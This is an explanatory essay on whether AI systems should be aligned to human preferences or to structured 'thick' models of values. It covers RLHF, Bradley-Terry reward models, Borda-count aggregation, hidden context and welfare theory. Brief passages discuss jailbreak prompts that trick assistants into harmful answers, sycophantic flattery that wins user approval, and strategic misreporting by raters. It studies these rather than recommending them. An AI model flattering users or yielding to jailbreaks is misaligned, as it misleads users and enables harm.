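# Preferences or structured values: what should AI systems be aligned to?

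## What do "thin" and "thick" mean when applied to preferences and values?

AI alignment aims to get AI systems to act reliably in line with the values of one or more people. "Human values" are too vague to give to a machine directly, so developers use a stand-in, usually a record of people's choices, such as which of two answers a rater picked, what a user clicked on, or how a crowd voted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the view behind this practice preferentist. On this view, preferences adequately represent human values, and AI systems should conform to them. The paper objects that preferences leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing preferences with structured descriptions of values and norms, which it calls "thick models of value". Defenders of preferences answer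 that rankings can capture more detail than critics think, are easier to check, and keep designers from deciding what is good for everyone else. Part of the disagreement is over words, since economists, philosophers and anthropologists use "preference", "thin" and "thick" quite differently.

Edelman and colleagues use the example of a student who asks an AI assistant for the answers to a take-home exam to show how little the instruction "be helpful to users" settles. The assistant could conclude that giving the answers helps the student pass, that refusing helps the student learn, or that explaining the concepts without the answers does some of both. Suppose the developer shows raters two draft replies. Answer A gives the solutions, and answer B explains the method and leaves the solving to the student. Most raters pick B. One thinks A would be cheating, another thinks the student will learn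 more from B, and another just dislikes A's clumsy layout, but the data record only that each of them preferred B to A. One rater picks A, believing that the exam is an old one the student is using for practice.

### Preferences as economists understand them

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. By itself it contains no reason for the ranking. Raters who answer "which reply is better?" give a stated preference. Economists call a preference "revealed" when an observer infers it from someone's choices, for example when a user keeps returning to an assistant that hands over solutions.

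A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a rater prefers B to A, the function could assign 2 to B and 1 to A, or 100 to B and 1 to A, because only the order matters in the basic, ordinal version. Measuring how strongly the rater prefers B requires more assumptions, usually about how they would choose between gambles.

Values, norms and reasons are different from either. A value, such as honesty or health, is something a person considers worth caring about and can offer as a reason for a choice. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about how to behave in a given role or situation, such as the rule at many universities that students do take-home exams unaided. A reason is a consideration that a person takes to count for or against doing something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list desires, evaluative judgments and even acts of will, such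 as the intention to pursue a certain career, among the things that can serve as reasons. The rater who objects to cheating has a norm in mind, and the one who wants the student to learn has a value. The one who dislikes the layout has a reason too, but few people would want an AI system to generalise it into a policy on exams.

Scholars disagree about what economists mean by "preference". The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in a 2011 book, and again in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), that economists treat preferences as subjective, comparative and total evaluations. Preferences are evaluations in the modest sense that they are rankings that influence choice. They are subjective because they rank options as the person understands them, even if that understanding is mistaken. They are comparative because a preference, unlike a wish, always ranks one thing against another.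 They are total because they take in everything that bears on the choice apart from the person's beliefs and the constraints on what is possible.

Hausman reads this definition off five conditions, or axioms, that economists place on preferences, often without listing them all:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who ranks B at least as high as A, and A at least as high as a flat refusal, also ranks B at least as high as the refusal.
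- **Context independence:** the ranking of two options does not change with the setting or with what else is on offer.
- **Stability:** the ranking stays largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- **Choice determination:** among the options that people know to be available, they never choose one while preferring another.

Hausman grants that real people violate all of these axioms. They cannot compare every pair of options, and they settle for what is good enough. He regards the axioms as idealisations that work well in limited settings, such as when a buyer chooses from a short list of cars.

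Context independence is a stronger requirement than it seems. In Hausman's example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, is on a diet or is wearing a good suit. A ranking that never changed with context would therefore have to rank whole states of the world, including details like the suit. Similarly, "explaining the method over giving the answers" cannot be anyone's preference in the strict sense, because it may reverse if the exam turns out to be a practice sheet.

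If preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine what people choose, then they must already include moral commitments, a point that critics of preferences sometimes overlook. A rater's dislike of cheating is as much a part of her preference for B as any matter of taste. Preferences in this sense need not be selfish or shallow. They need not be well considered either, since "total" here is the opposite of "partial", not of "careless". The only problem is that the ranking combines all these considerations, and nobody can separate them by looking at the ranking alone.

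Much of the data that AI developers collect does not fit Hausman's definition of a preference. A rater who marks which answer is more helpful, or more harmless, gives a partial evaluation, like someone who ranks restaurants by price alone. By that definition, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right to complain that applied alignment techniques confuse judgments about one norm with all-things-considered preferences.

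Hausman thinks preferences cannot be defined simply as choices, without reference to mental states. He uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which two men eat at the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he falsely believes that his favourite has closed. They make the same choice despite having different preferences. The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies that one can describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that the second man's options did not include his favourite. Hausman answers that an observer can then no longer identify the options from behaviour alone. His answer has some force for AI, because a log of clicks does not contain the users' beliefs. The rater who picked A would probably have picked B if he had known that the exam counted.

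Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), rejects Hausman's definition and doubts that economics needs an explicit one. He may be right about economics, but the question is harder to avoid in alignment, where somebody has to decide what a rater's click indicates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three things that "preference" can mean: a disposition to choose, a subjective liking, and an all-things-considered judgment. They point out that in all three senses, the concept contains only the notion that one option is better than another.

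### Thick concepts, thick descriptions and thick moralities

Philosophers call that bareness thinness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, by Pekka Väyrynen, the label goes back to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, do little more than evaluate, while thick ones, such as kind, cruel, tactful and selfish, also describe. Calling an act bad implies very little about what the act was like, but an act can only be selfish if the agent put herself first to some degree. In Williams's words, thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Ranking B above A is a thin judgment. Calling A dishonest is a thick one, because one can check whether the student would be passing off someone else's work as his own, and because people who accept the description usually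 see it as a reason against A.

The distinction is less sharp than the examples suggest. Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only part of how people commonly use it, and Väyrynen's entry mentions "honest" as a word that might count as purely descriptive. Thick words also carry commitments. Someone who rejects a certain sexual morality will not want to call anything "chaste" or "lewd", even when she agrees with its adherents about what people did, but she can still use "better" and "worse". So a thick vocabulary conveys more information than a thin one, but fewer people will be willing to use it.

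Anthropologists use "thin" and "thick" for descriptions of conduct. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, took the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined boys rapidly contracting their right eyelids. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, a third is parodying the wink to amuse others, and a boy unsure of his talent for parody may be rehearsing in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. "Rapidly contracting his right eyelids" is the thin description, and the thick one gives what the boy is doing, for whom, and under which shared code. A rater's click can be described in the same two ways. "She pressed the right-hand button" is a thin description, and "she marked down a reply that would have helped a student cheat, as the guidelines require" is a thick one.

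Thick descriptions in this sense differ from descriptions in thick concepts because, as Väyrynen notes, they need not praise or blame anybody. Ryle and Geertz may also not have meant the same thing by the term. The philosopher Vincent Descombes argues in *La confusion des langues* that for Ryle a thick description is simply a thin one with adverbial details added, such as "on purpose", "to a friend" or "by an agreed signal". For Geertz, the ethnographer must interpret people's own interpretations of what they and their neighbours are doing. On Descombes's reading of Ryle, a developer could thicken click data by recording more circumstances around each choice, such as the rater's instructions and what she believed about the exam, but on Geertz's view somebody would still have to interpret the data.

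The political theorist Michael Walzer changed the meaning again in *Thick and Thin* (1994), which acknowledges a debt to Geertz but uses "thick" for moral argument full of references to a particular history and culture. Thin morality is the part that outsiders recognise. His example is a film clip from 1989 of marchers in Prague with signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood at once that the marchers wanted an end to lies and arbitrary arrests, though they would have struggled to follow a Czech debate about health care. Walzer insists that "thin" does not mean minor or shallow, because people make minimal demands with the most passion. He thinks that morality is thick from the start and appears in its thin form only on special occasions.

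A judgment can be thin in one of these senses and thick in another. One of Walzer's examples of minimal morality is the prophet Isaiah's condemnation of "grinding the face of the poor". It is thin in Walzer's sense because almost anyone can recognise the act as unjust, but thick in Williams's sense because it describes what the oppressor does as well as condemning it. The preference "B over A" is as thin as a judgment can be in Williams's sense, but it can be thick in Walzer's. The rater may have based it on an understanding of exams peculiar to her own country's universities, and people elsewhere might not agree. Calling preferences "thin" therefore doesn't imply that they are universal, and a thin morality need not be poor in content.

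### Three ways to represent values

Edelman and colleagues say they take "thick" from philosophers' thick concepts and anthropologists' thick descriptions, and they add a requirement found in neither. They want to avoid two kinds of thinness. Preferences lack information about justification and social meaning, and unstructured text lacks any commitment about what values are. A document full of words like "honest" and "tactful" would therefore fall short of their standard, even though Williams would have considered its vocabulary thick. "Structured" would be a plainer name for what they want.

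Their comparison covers three ways of representing what people care about. The preference-based approach represents values as an ordering of options or as a utility function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes this approach, training a model towards the answers that raters favour when comparing them. In the exam case, it records "B over A".

With values-as-text, people write their values in ordinary language, as in OpenAI's Model Spec or a constitution (a list of principles for a model to follow). An entry might be "be helpful, but do not help users cheat". The text follows no fixed scheme for what counts as a value or which principle takes priority when two conflict.

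A thick model of value is a structured representation that records what values and norms are for, how they relate and what justifies them. For example, an entry might record that students do graded work unaided so that grades are fair and students learn, and that the fairness reason doesn't apply to ungraded work. A system that applied this entry could treat the practice sheet differently from the exam, which it could not do from "B over A" alone. Edelman and colleagues compare the structure to a grammar, which constrains the form of sentences but not their content. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

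### Evidence and target

"Aligning AI with preferences" can mean treating preferences as evidence that a system learns from, or as the target its designers want it to conform to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues split the preferentist approach into four theses that people often hold together. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility, which is utility weighted by probability. The third is that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. The first thesis concerns what people's choices are evidence of, and the last two set a target. A developer can accept either part without the other.

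A company could collect only comparisons like B over A and treat them as fallible clues to how a good tutor behaves. Its evidence would consist of preferences, but its target would be a standard of good tutoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a target of this kind. They propose normative standards suited to a system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. Another company might interview each rater for an hour about honesty and learning, but if it used the transcripts only to predict more accurately which answer each customer will pick, its target would still be purely preferentist despite the rich evidence.

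The objection that comparisons lose people's reasons is about evidence, and a developer can partly address it by asking more questions. The objection that the student may sincerely prefer A and be worse off for getting it is about what the AI is aligned to, so better data about the student's preferences would not address it.

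## What do rankings, clicks and votes keep of a person's judgment, and what do they lose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a large set of prompts, such as the student's request for help with the exam. For each prompt the developer obtains two answers, often by having the model write both, and a rater picks the better one. Some developers let raters declare a tie, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Without that option, raters have to choose even when both answers are bad. The developer ends up with a list of prompts, each with a winning and a losing answer.

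To get a training signal out of this list, developers need a formula that links choices to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths imperfectly. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. The scores therefore have no zero point, and a high score means only that an answer would probably beat the alternatives, not that it is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls the formula for these probabilities a useful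 approximation that often works well.

The developer then fits a reward model, typically a pretrained language model with a small extra network on top, which outputs one number for any prompt and answer. Fitting adjusts the model so that its numbers make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the raters by scoring the assistant's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving far from the original model discourages odd text that happens to score well.

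Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs directly, without a reward model. With the penalty in place, the best possible assistant has a known mathematical form, in which an answer's score depends on how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the original model was. Developers can therefore put that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score. The data and the formula are the same as in RLHF. Both methods assume one score per answer, so they can only express preferences that run in a consistent order, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes of RLHF. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no set of scores will fit all three preferences.

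### One score for different reasons

Suppose 100 raters compare A, which gives the student the solutions, with B, which explains the method, and 60 of them choose A. The formula fits this result when the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The calculation uses only how many raters chose each reply, not why. The 60 may think students have the right to decide for themselves how to use the solutions, they may like A because it is longer, or they may have clicked on the first decent reply they saw because A came first on the screen.

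Now suppose a user writes that she has decided to resign and wants a short letter for her manager. Reply C is the letter, and reply D is a page of reasons to reconsider, followed by the letter. Raters who care about autonomy choose C, those who like length choose D, and those who go by position choose whichever reply comes first. The exam data are equally consistent with all three groups, so a reward model fitted only to those data would have no good basis for ranking C and D.

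Real datasets do better than this because they contain thousands of prompts, and some of the long answers will ignore what the user asked for. Those cases help show whether raters were favoring length or autonomy. Shuffling the answers controls for position, since raters who always click the first one will then choose A only half the time. The problem remains wherever two reasons support the same answer throughout the data, and developers often discover these overlaps only after the model gets a prompt where the reasons support different answers.

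The formula also treats disagreement as noise. The gap is 0.41 whether 100 people all waver, each choosing A six times out of ten, or 60 of them are certain of A and 40 are certain of B.

### When a minority has more at stake

Suppose 55 raters choose A and gain 1 unit of benefit each from it, while 45 choose B because A would cause them to lose 10 units each. The fitted gap between A and B is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 in A's favour, so the assistant will learn to give A. But giving everyone A has an average effect of (55 × 1 − 45 × 10)/100 = −3.95. The gap would still be 0.20 if the 45 stood to lose 1,000 each, because it depends only on how many raters chose each option.

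This result depends on the raters being decisive. If they wavered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, those with 1 at stake would choose A about 73% of the time, and those with 10 at stake would almost never choose it. A would then win about 40% of the comparisons, and the model would score B higher. Wavering can therefore indicate how strongly people feel, but only if they waver more over small matters than over large ones, and many people are sure about small matters.

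*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic hypothetical example. A company builds an assistant that helps American high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which replies they prefer. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the grant to afford college. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not available to the reward model, such as family income in this example.

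It is not obvious that the developer should maximise the average instead. Calculating the −3.95 requires a common unit for one person's gains and another's losses, and many economists doubt that such a unit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Their main result is that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that the raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that the data are unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions, but in the paper's small simulation the learned scores closely matched the Borda count and differed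 from average utility.

Under Borda count, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters rank the solutions (A) first, the explanation of the method (B) second and a flat refusal (C) last. The other 40 object to cheating, so they rank B first, C second and A last. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins, averaged over the other answers.

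| Answer | Only A and B in the data | C added | C added, and the 60 misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the solutions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: explains the method | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C: refuses | not in the data | 20% | 50% |

Without refusals in the data, the assistant learns to hand over the solutions (A). With them, it learns to explain the method (B), although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer A to B. Adding refusals to the comparison shows that B is acceptable to everyone, while A is the last choice of 40 people. Comparing more kinds of answer can therefore recover some of the lost information about strength of feeling. But the result could be called arbitrary, since nobody changed their mind about A and B, and it depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

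The last column shows what happens if the 60 raters falsely claim to prefer a refusal to an explanation. B drops to last place and they get A. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward this sort of lie, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same problem. Paid raters have little to gain from lying about exam help, but users who know their feedback trains the assistant might have more.

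The paper also shows that pooling does no harm when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the learned order then matches the order of average utility. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because income affects people's view of some replies much more than others. In general, no method that learns only from comparisons is guaranteed to recover the order of average utility, even with unlimited data. Recovery can fail even when most raters prefer the answer with the higher average utility in every pair.

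### Which losses can better preference data repair?

Comparisons may not record how strongly a rater preferred her choice, the context in which she chose, her reasons, or whether she was reporting a taste or applying a rule. Better data would help with some of these more than with others.

Strength of preference is the easiest missing information to ask for, because raters can mark each answer out of ten instead of only picking the better one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to raters' utilities by ordinary least-squares regression would learn their average, even with context hidden. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, it would learn that A is worse than B by 3.95. But developers cannot observe utilities and can only ask for marks. One rater's nine may be another's six, and raters who know that the developer will average their marks have a reason to give only tens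 and zeros.

Developers can recover context by recording more of it and feeding it to the reward model. If the record notes that an exam is an old one used for practice, the model can learn to give solutions in that case and to explain the method otherwise. Recording an applicant's family income would similarly help it learn which answers about the Pell Grant suit which applicants. Neither change requires a new idea of what values are. But developers have to guess which facts matter, and applicants may not want to tell a chatbot what their parents earn.

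How a developer should respond to disagreement among raters depends on whether they were following a taste or a rule. If 60 of 100 raters simply like A better, opinion is divided, and the developer might serve the two groups differently. If 60 judge that A complies with a guideline on cheating, then either some raters have misread the guideline or it is unclear, and the developer should find out which. The fitted gap between A and B is 0.41 in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of disagreement produced it.

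Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a developer mixes judgments made under different instructions. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its pairs of replies on helpfulness and honesty, and the other half on harmlessness. The researchers fitted one reward model to each half and one to both together. They gave the models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into harmful answers.

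The model fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The model fitted to the harmlessness data did so for only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying which of two ordinary replies raters had found more helpful. The combined model scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of the prompts. It was trained on two sets of judgments made by different criteria, with no record of which criterion applied to which pair.

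Keeping that record would have been the simplest repair, but when raters silently interpret the same instruction in different ways, there is no record to keep. For such cases, the paper proposes that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something is missing from the data but doesn't show what. The estimates did detect the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The replies themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half. Judging each reply by the low end of its range reduced how often one version preferred harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no change in how well it judged helpfulness. That version was still about two percentage points worse at judging helpfulness than the ordinary combined model. The tests covered only reward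 models, not assistants trained with them.

The reasons behind a judgment are the hardest part to recover from preference data. A developer can write pairs in which autonomy and length favor different replies, like the two about the resignation letter, and see which replies raters choose. But this only tests reasons the developer has already thought of. To discover others, someone has to ask the raters. Their explanations are not preference data, and they may be unreliable, as experiments that secretly swap people's choices suggest.

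### Clicks

A user's click records less of their judgment than a rater's comparison does. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button has usually seen one reply, so there is no rejected reply to compare it with unless the developer supplies one. They also have no instructions about what to judge, and users who don't press the button leave no record. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic may train on chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons, and on chats from users who agree to share their data.

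Users know their own situation better than a hired rater does. A student who asks for solutions to an exam knows whether the exam counts, while a rater can only guess. But a thumbs-up from the student doesn't convey that knowledge. The developer cannot tell whether the solutions helped him revise or cheat, or whether he liked a compliment on his question (sycophancy, or flattery that wins approval). Logs can also record things that paid comparisons leave out, such as what the user asked next, so a developer may be able to reconstruct some of the context. The reconstruction is an interpretation, and its quality depends on the developer's assumptions about what a satisfied user does.

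### Votes on statements

Agreeing or disagreeing with a written statement preserves more of a person's judgment than choosing between two responses does. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public proposed principles for a model and voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's proposals. A vote on "the AI should not help students cheat" is explicitly about cheating, while a choice of response B over response A is not.

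The participants submitted 275 statements. The researchers ranked these by "group-aware consensus", a score that is high when each cluster of like-minded voters tends to agree with the statement. It averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. They took statements from the top of the list to collect up to 95 different ideas, and used these as the model's constitution. To measure division, they built an index that is close to 1 when agreeing and disagreeing votes are evenly split and close to 0 when one side has a clear majority. They then multiplied it by the proportion of votes that were not passes, because they took a pass to indicate neutrality or indecision. A statement with 40 votes for, 40 against and 20 passes would have an index of 1 and an adjusted index of 0.8. Polarisation was low overall. But a voter may also pass because she finds the statement badly worded or does not understand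 it, and the adjustment treats her as neutral too.

Votes, like comparisons, don't record how strongly people feel. Someone who mildly agrees counts the same as someone who sees the matter as a question of conscience. People can also agree with two statements that conflict. If a voter wants the AI to be as helpful as possible and also wants it not to help students cheat, those votes don't show what it should do when a student claims that the exam is an old one. Votes can capture an exception only if somebody thinks to submit it as a separate statement.

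*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours written principles over "opaque choices by crowdworkers", because the public can read and debate the principles. But it objects that the collective process for choosing them is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score reduces this problem, since a statement that one cluster rejects scores poorly even if it has many supporters overall. However, the score protects a minority only if its members took part and were numerous enough to form a cluster.

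Voting on statements might work better than comparing replies in the Pell Grant case, because voters judge what the assistant should do for everyone rather than what they would like to read. A wealthy student who skips over grant information in her own chats may still agree that an admissions assistant should tell applicants about grants. Agreement on a statement doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, however. The researchers found differences in behaviour consistent with the differences between constitutions, but they left direct measurement of the model's adherence to its constitution for future work.

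### How common is the reliance on preferences?

The most systematic evidence on research practice comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), some of them at Google. They started from four highly cited papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and sorted them by citation count. They then discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defines "value", whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as principles, and whether its account of values is thin or thick.

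The reviewers found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, and principles are the basis in 9%. About 90% treat values as measurable, 87% use utility maximisation, and 91% do not specify whose values a system should follow. The reviewers classed 66% of the papers as thin and only 3% as thick.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The reviewers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time on whether it was thin or thick, so the 66% and 3% are closer to the reviewers' impressions than to a measurement. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70%. The counts of raters are also inconsistent. According to the review, 29 of the 94 papers give the size of their rater pool, but 77% of the papers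 with human raters do not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than 94.

The sample also skews the result. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The 82% figure describes the literature that grew out of RLHF and is little evidence about alignment research that never cites it. The sample ends in 2024. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that it is small, that their questions were hard to reduce to fixed answers, and that they are not offering an objective survey. The finding that most papers leave "values" undefined is probably sound, although agreement on that question was only 75.1%.

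Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the card, the later stages of training aim for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, a written specification. Officially, then, the company uses people's comparisons as evidence and a text as the target. Its summary of training content, which the EU's AI Act requires, mentions preference data in reinforcement learning for both text and images, but doesn't distinguish preferences that people expressed from those that other models generated.

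Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the material for the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention human comparisons. It lists human-generated text, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data, and material that OpenAI and its vendors create, including examples of office work by experienced professionals.

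That silence is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using comparisons, since the summaries describe data in broad categories and comparisons could fall under several of them. OpenAI's safety overview of the same model attributes part of an improvement in alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but that grading could be done by human raters, other models or automatic checks. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, had already found it unclear exactly how the company acquires data. None of the three companies' training summaries gives the share of training based on human comparisons.

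## Are people better off when they get what they prefer?

Whether the student with the take-home exam is better off getting the solutions he prefers depends on what being better off means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, well-being is what is ultimately good for a person, and theories of it usually fall into three families. Hedonists would look at the pleasure and pain the solutions bring him. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, perhaps including knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists would ask whether he got what he wanted.

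### Why economists adopted the preference-satisfaction theory

According to the economists' version of the desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that the world matches her preferences. Heathwood points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, what she wants only has to happen, and she need not know that it did or feel anything about it.

Economists arrived at this view partly because they needed something to measure. In 1920 A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. Nobody can observe these from outside, so he proposed to measure them by how much money people would pay for the things they desired. If someone will pay £3 for a concert and £1 for a book, she presumably expects more satisfaction from the concert. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of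 preferences as welfare itself. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi argued that the ultimate criterion of a person's good could only be "his own wants and his own preferences".

The theory also has philosophical appeal. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must connect with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how a gift benefits a person who will never take any interest in it. And the theory lets economists use each person's own ranking of ways of life instead of making one themselves.

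The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer state the theory very strictly. They wrote in 2008 that one policy counts as better than another for an individual if and only if the individual would choose it. Hausman quotes this claim and thinks it is mistaken. A developer who grades an assistant on its users' choices applies nearly the same standard to replies.

### Cases in which preference and welfare come apart

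False beliefs are the simplest problem. Heathwood describes a diner who badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood thinks the simple theory can handle this case. Eating the pie is good in itself for the diner, but it frustrates his later desires to feel well and go on a hike, so he is worse off overall. That seems right, but it depends on counting everything that follows from the choice. A student who gives a set of solutions a thumbs-up usually does so before his next exam, so the log records the desire he satisfied but none of the later ones he frustrated.

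People also have preferences about things that never affect their own lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. On the unrestricted theory, which counts every preference, Parfit's life has gone better. Most people find this hard to believe. One response is to count only preferences about states of affairs that require the person's own existence, but then a devoted fan gains nothing when her team wins. Another is to count only what enters the person's awareness, but then a partner's secret affair does no harm to someone who never finds out. Some philosophers reject both restrictions and accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit.

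*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) raises a different difficulty by separating two ways of caring about others. Sympathy means that another person's suffering makes one's own life worse, so relieving it also helps oneself. Commitment means acting on a principle despite expecting that some alternative would leave one better off. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The boy who chooses first takes the large one, and his friend complains that this is unfair. Asked which he would have taken, the friend says the small one, and the first boy replies that this is the one he got. If the friend would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would have had nothing to complain about. His annoyance suggests commitment, in which case his preference for the small apple was not a sign that it was better for him.

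Heathwood discusses a related argument that the preference theory makes self-sacrifice impossible, since a person who knowingly does what she most prefers would always be serving her own interests. He replies that the outcome a person prefers overall can give her less desire satisfaction than another would. A woman may turn down a job abroad because she prefers, on the whole, to nurse a neighbour, even though the job would have satisfied dozens of her desires over many years. This reply allows for self-sacrifice, but it gives up the idea that what she prefers overall is what is best for her.

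People can also adjust their wants to what they can get. Elster (1983) named *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is preference satisfaction, keeping the grapes from the fox does not make him worse off. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum (2000) describes severely malnourished women she spoke to near Mahabubnagar, in India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme raised these problems with them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. If welfare is preference satisfaction, the programme may have made them worse off by teaching them to want more.

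Adapting to a loss can be good for a person. A runner who takes up chess after a knee injury, and comes to love it, has probably done well. But she and the villagers both now want roughly what they have, so the preference theory can't distinguish the two cases by current preferences alone.

Parfit imagines offering to inject someone with a harmless but addictive drug. She would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he would supply free for life. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that she should accept, but few people would. One could count only the desires that people want to have, which would exclude the craving. Heathwood objects that this would also exclude the wants of animals and of people who never reflect on their desires. He sees more promise in distinguishing between finding something truly appealing and merely being disposed to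 pursue it. The psychologist Kent Berridge draws a similar line between "liking" and "wanting", which he thinks helps to explain addiction. A log of behaviour does not capture this distinction because it records only what people pursue.

Self-control can be weak even when no drug is involved. In a 1998 field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to ask for an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

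### Informed and laundered preferences

The usual fix is to replace people's actual preferences with better ones. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of preference satisfaction theory. The actual version counts the preferences people have. The ideal version counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli defends a version in between, which counts preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgment, even if these remain partly uninformed and inconsistent.

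The ideal version handles the cherry pie easily, since the diner would not want it if he knew about his allergy. But it creates a problem that the philosopher James Griffin illustrated with caviar. Griffin might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. A common reply is to ask what his fully informed self would want for his actual self. But the informed self might despise his ignorant self and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual one, but then the definition of a person's good is circular.

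More information would not change some preferences, since a sadist may already know how his victim feels. Harsanyi therefore wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Goodin (1986), in *Laundering Preferences*, defended cleaning up preferences before adding them together, rather than overruling a bad total afterwards. Some of his reasons come from the person's own point of view, as when a smoker wishes she did not want to smoke. Those reasons may not apply to malice, because a malicious person may be content with his motives. Other economists and philosophers resist Harsanyi's exclusion because what is good for a person is a separate matter from what is morally good. A sadist who gets his way may be better off, and his gain may be what makes the outcome wrong.

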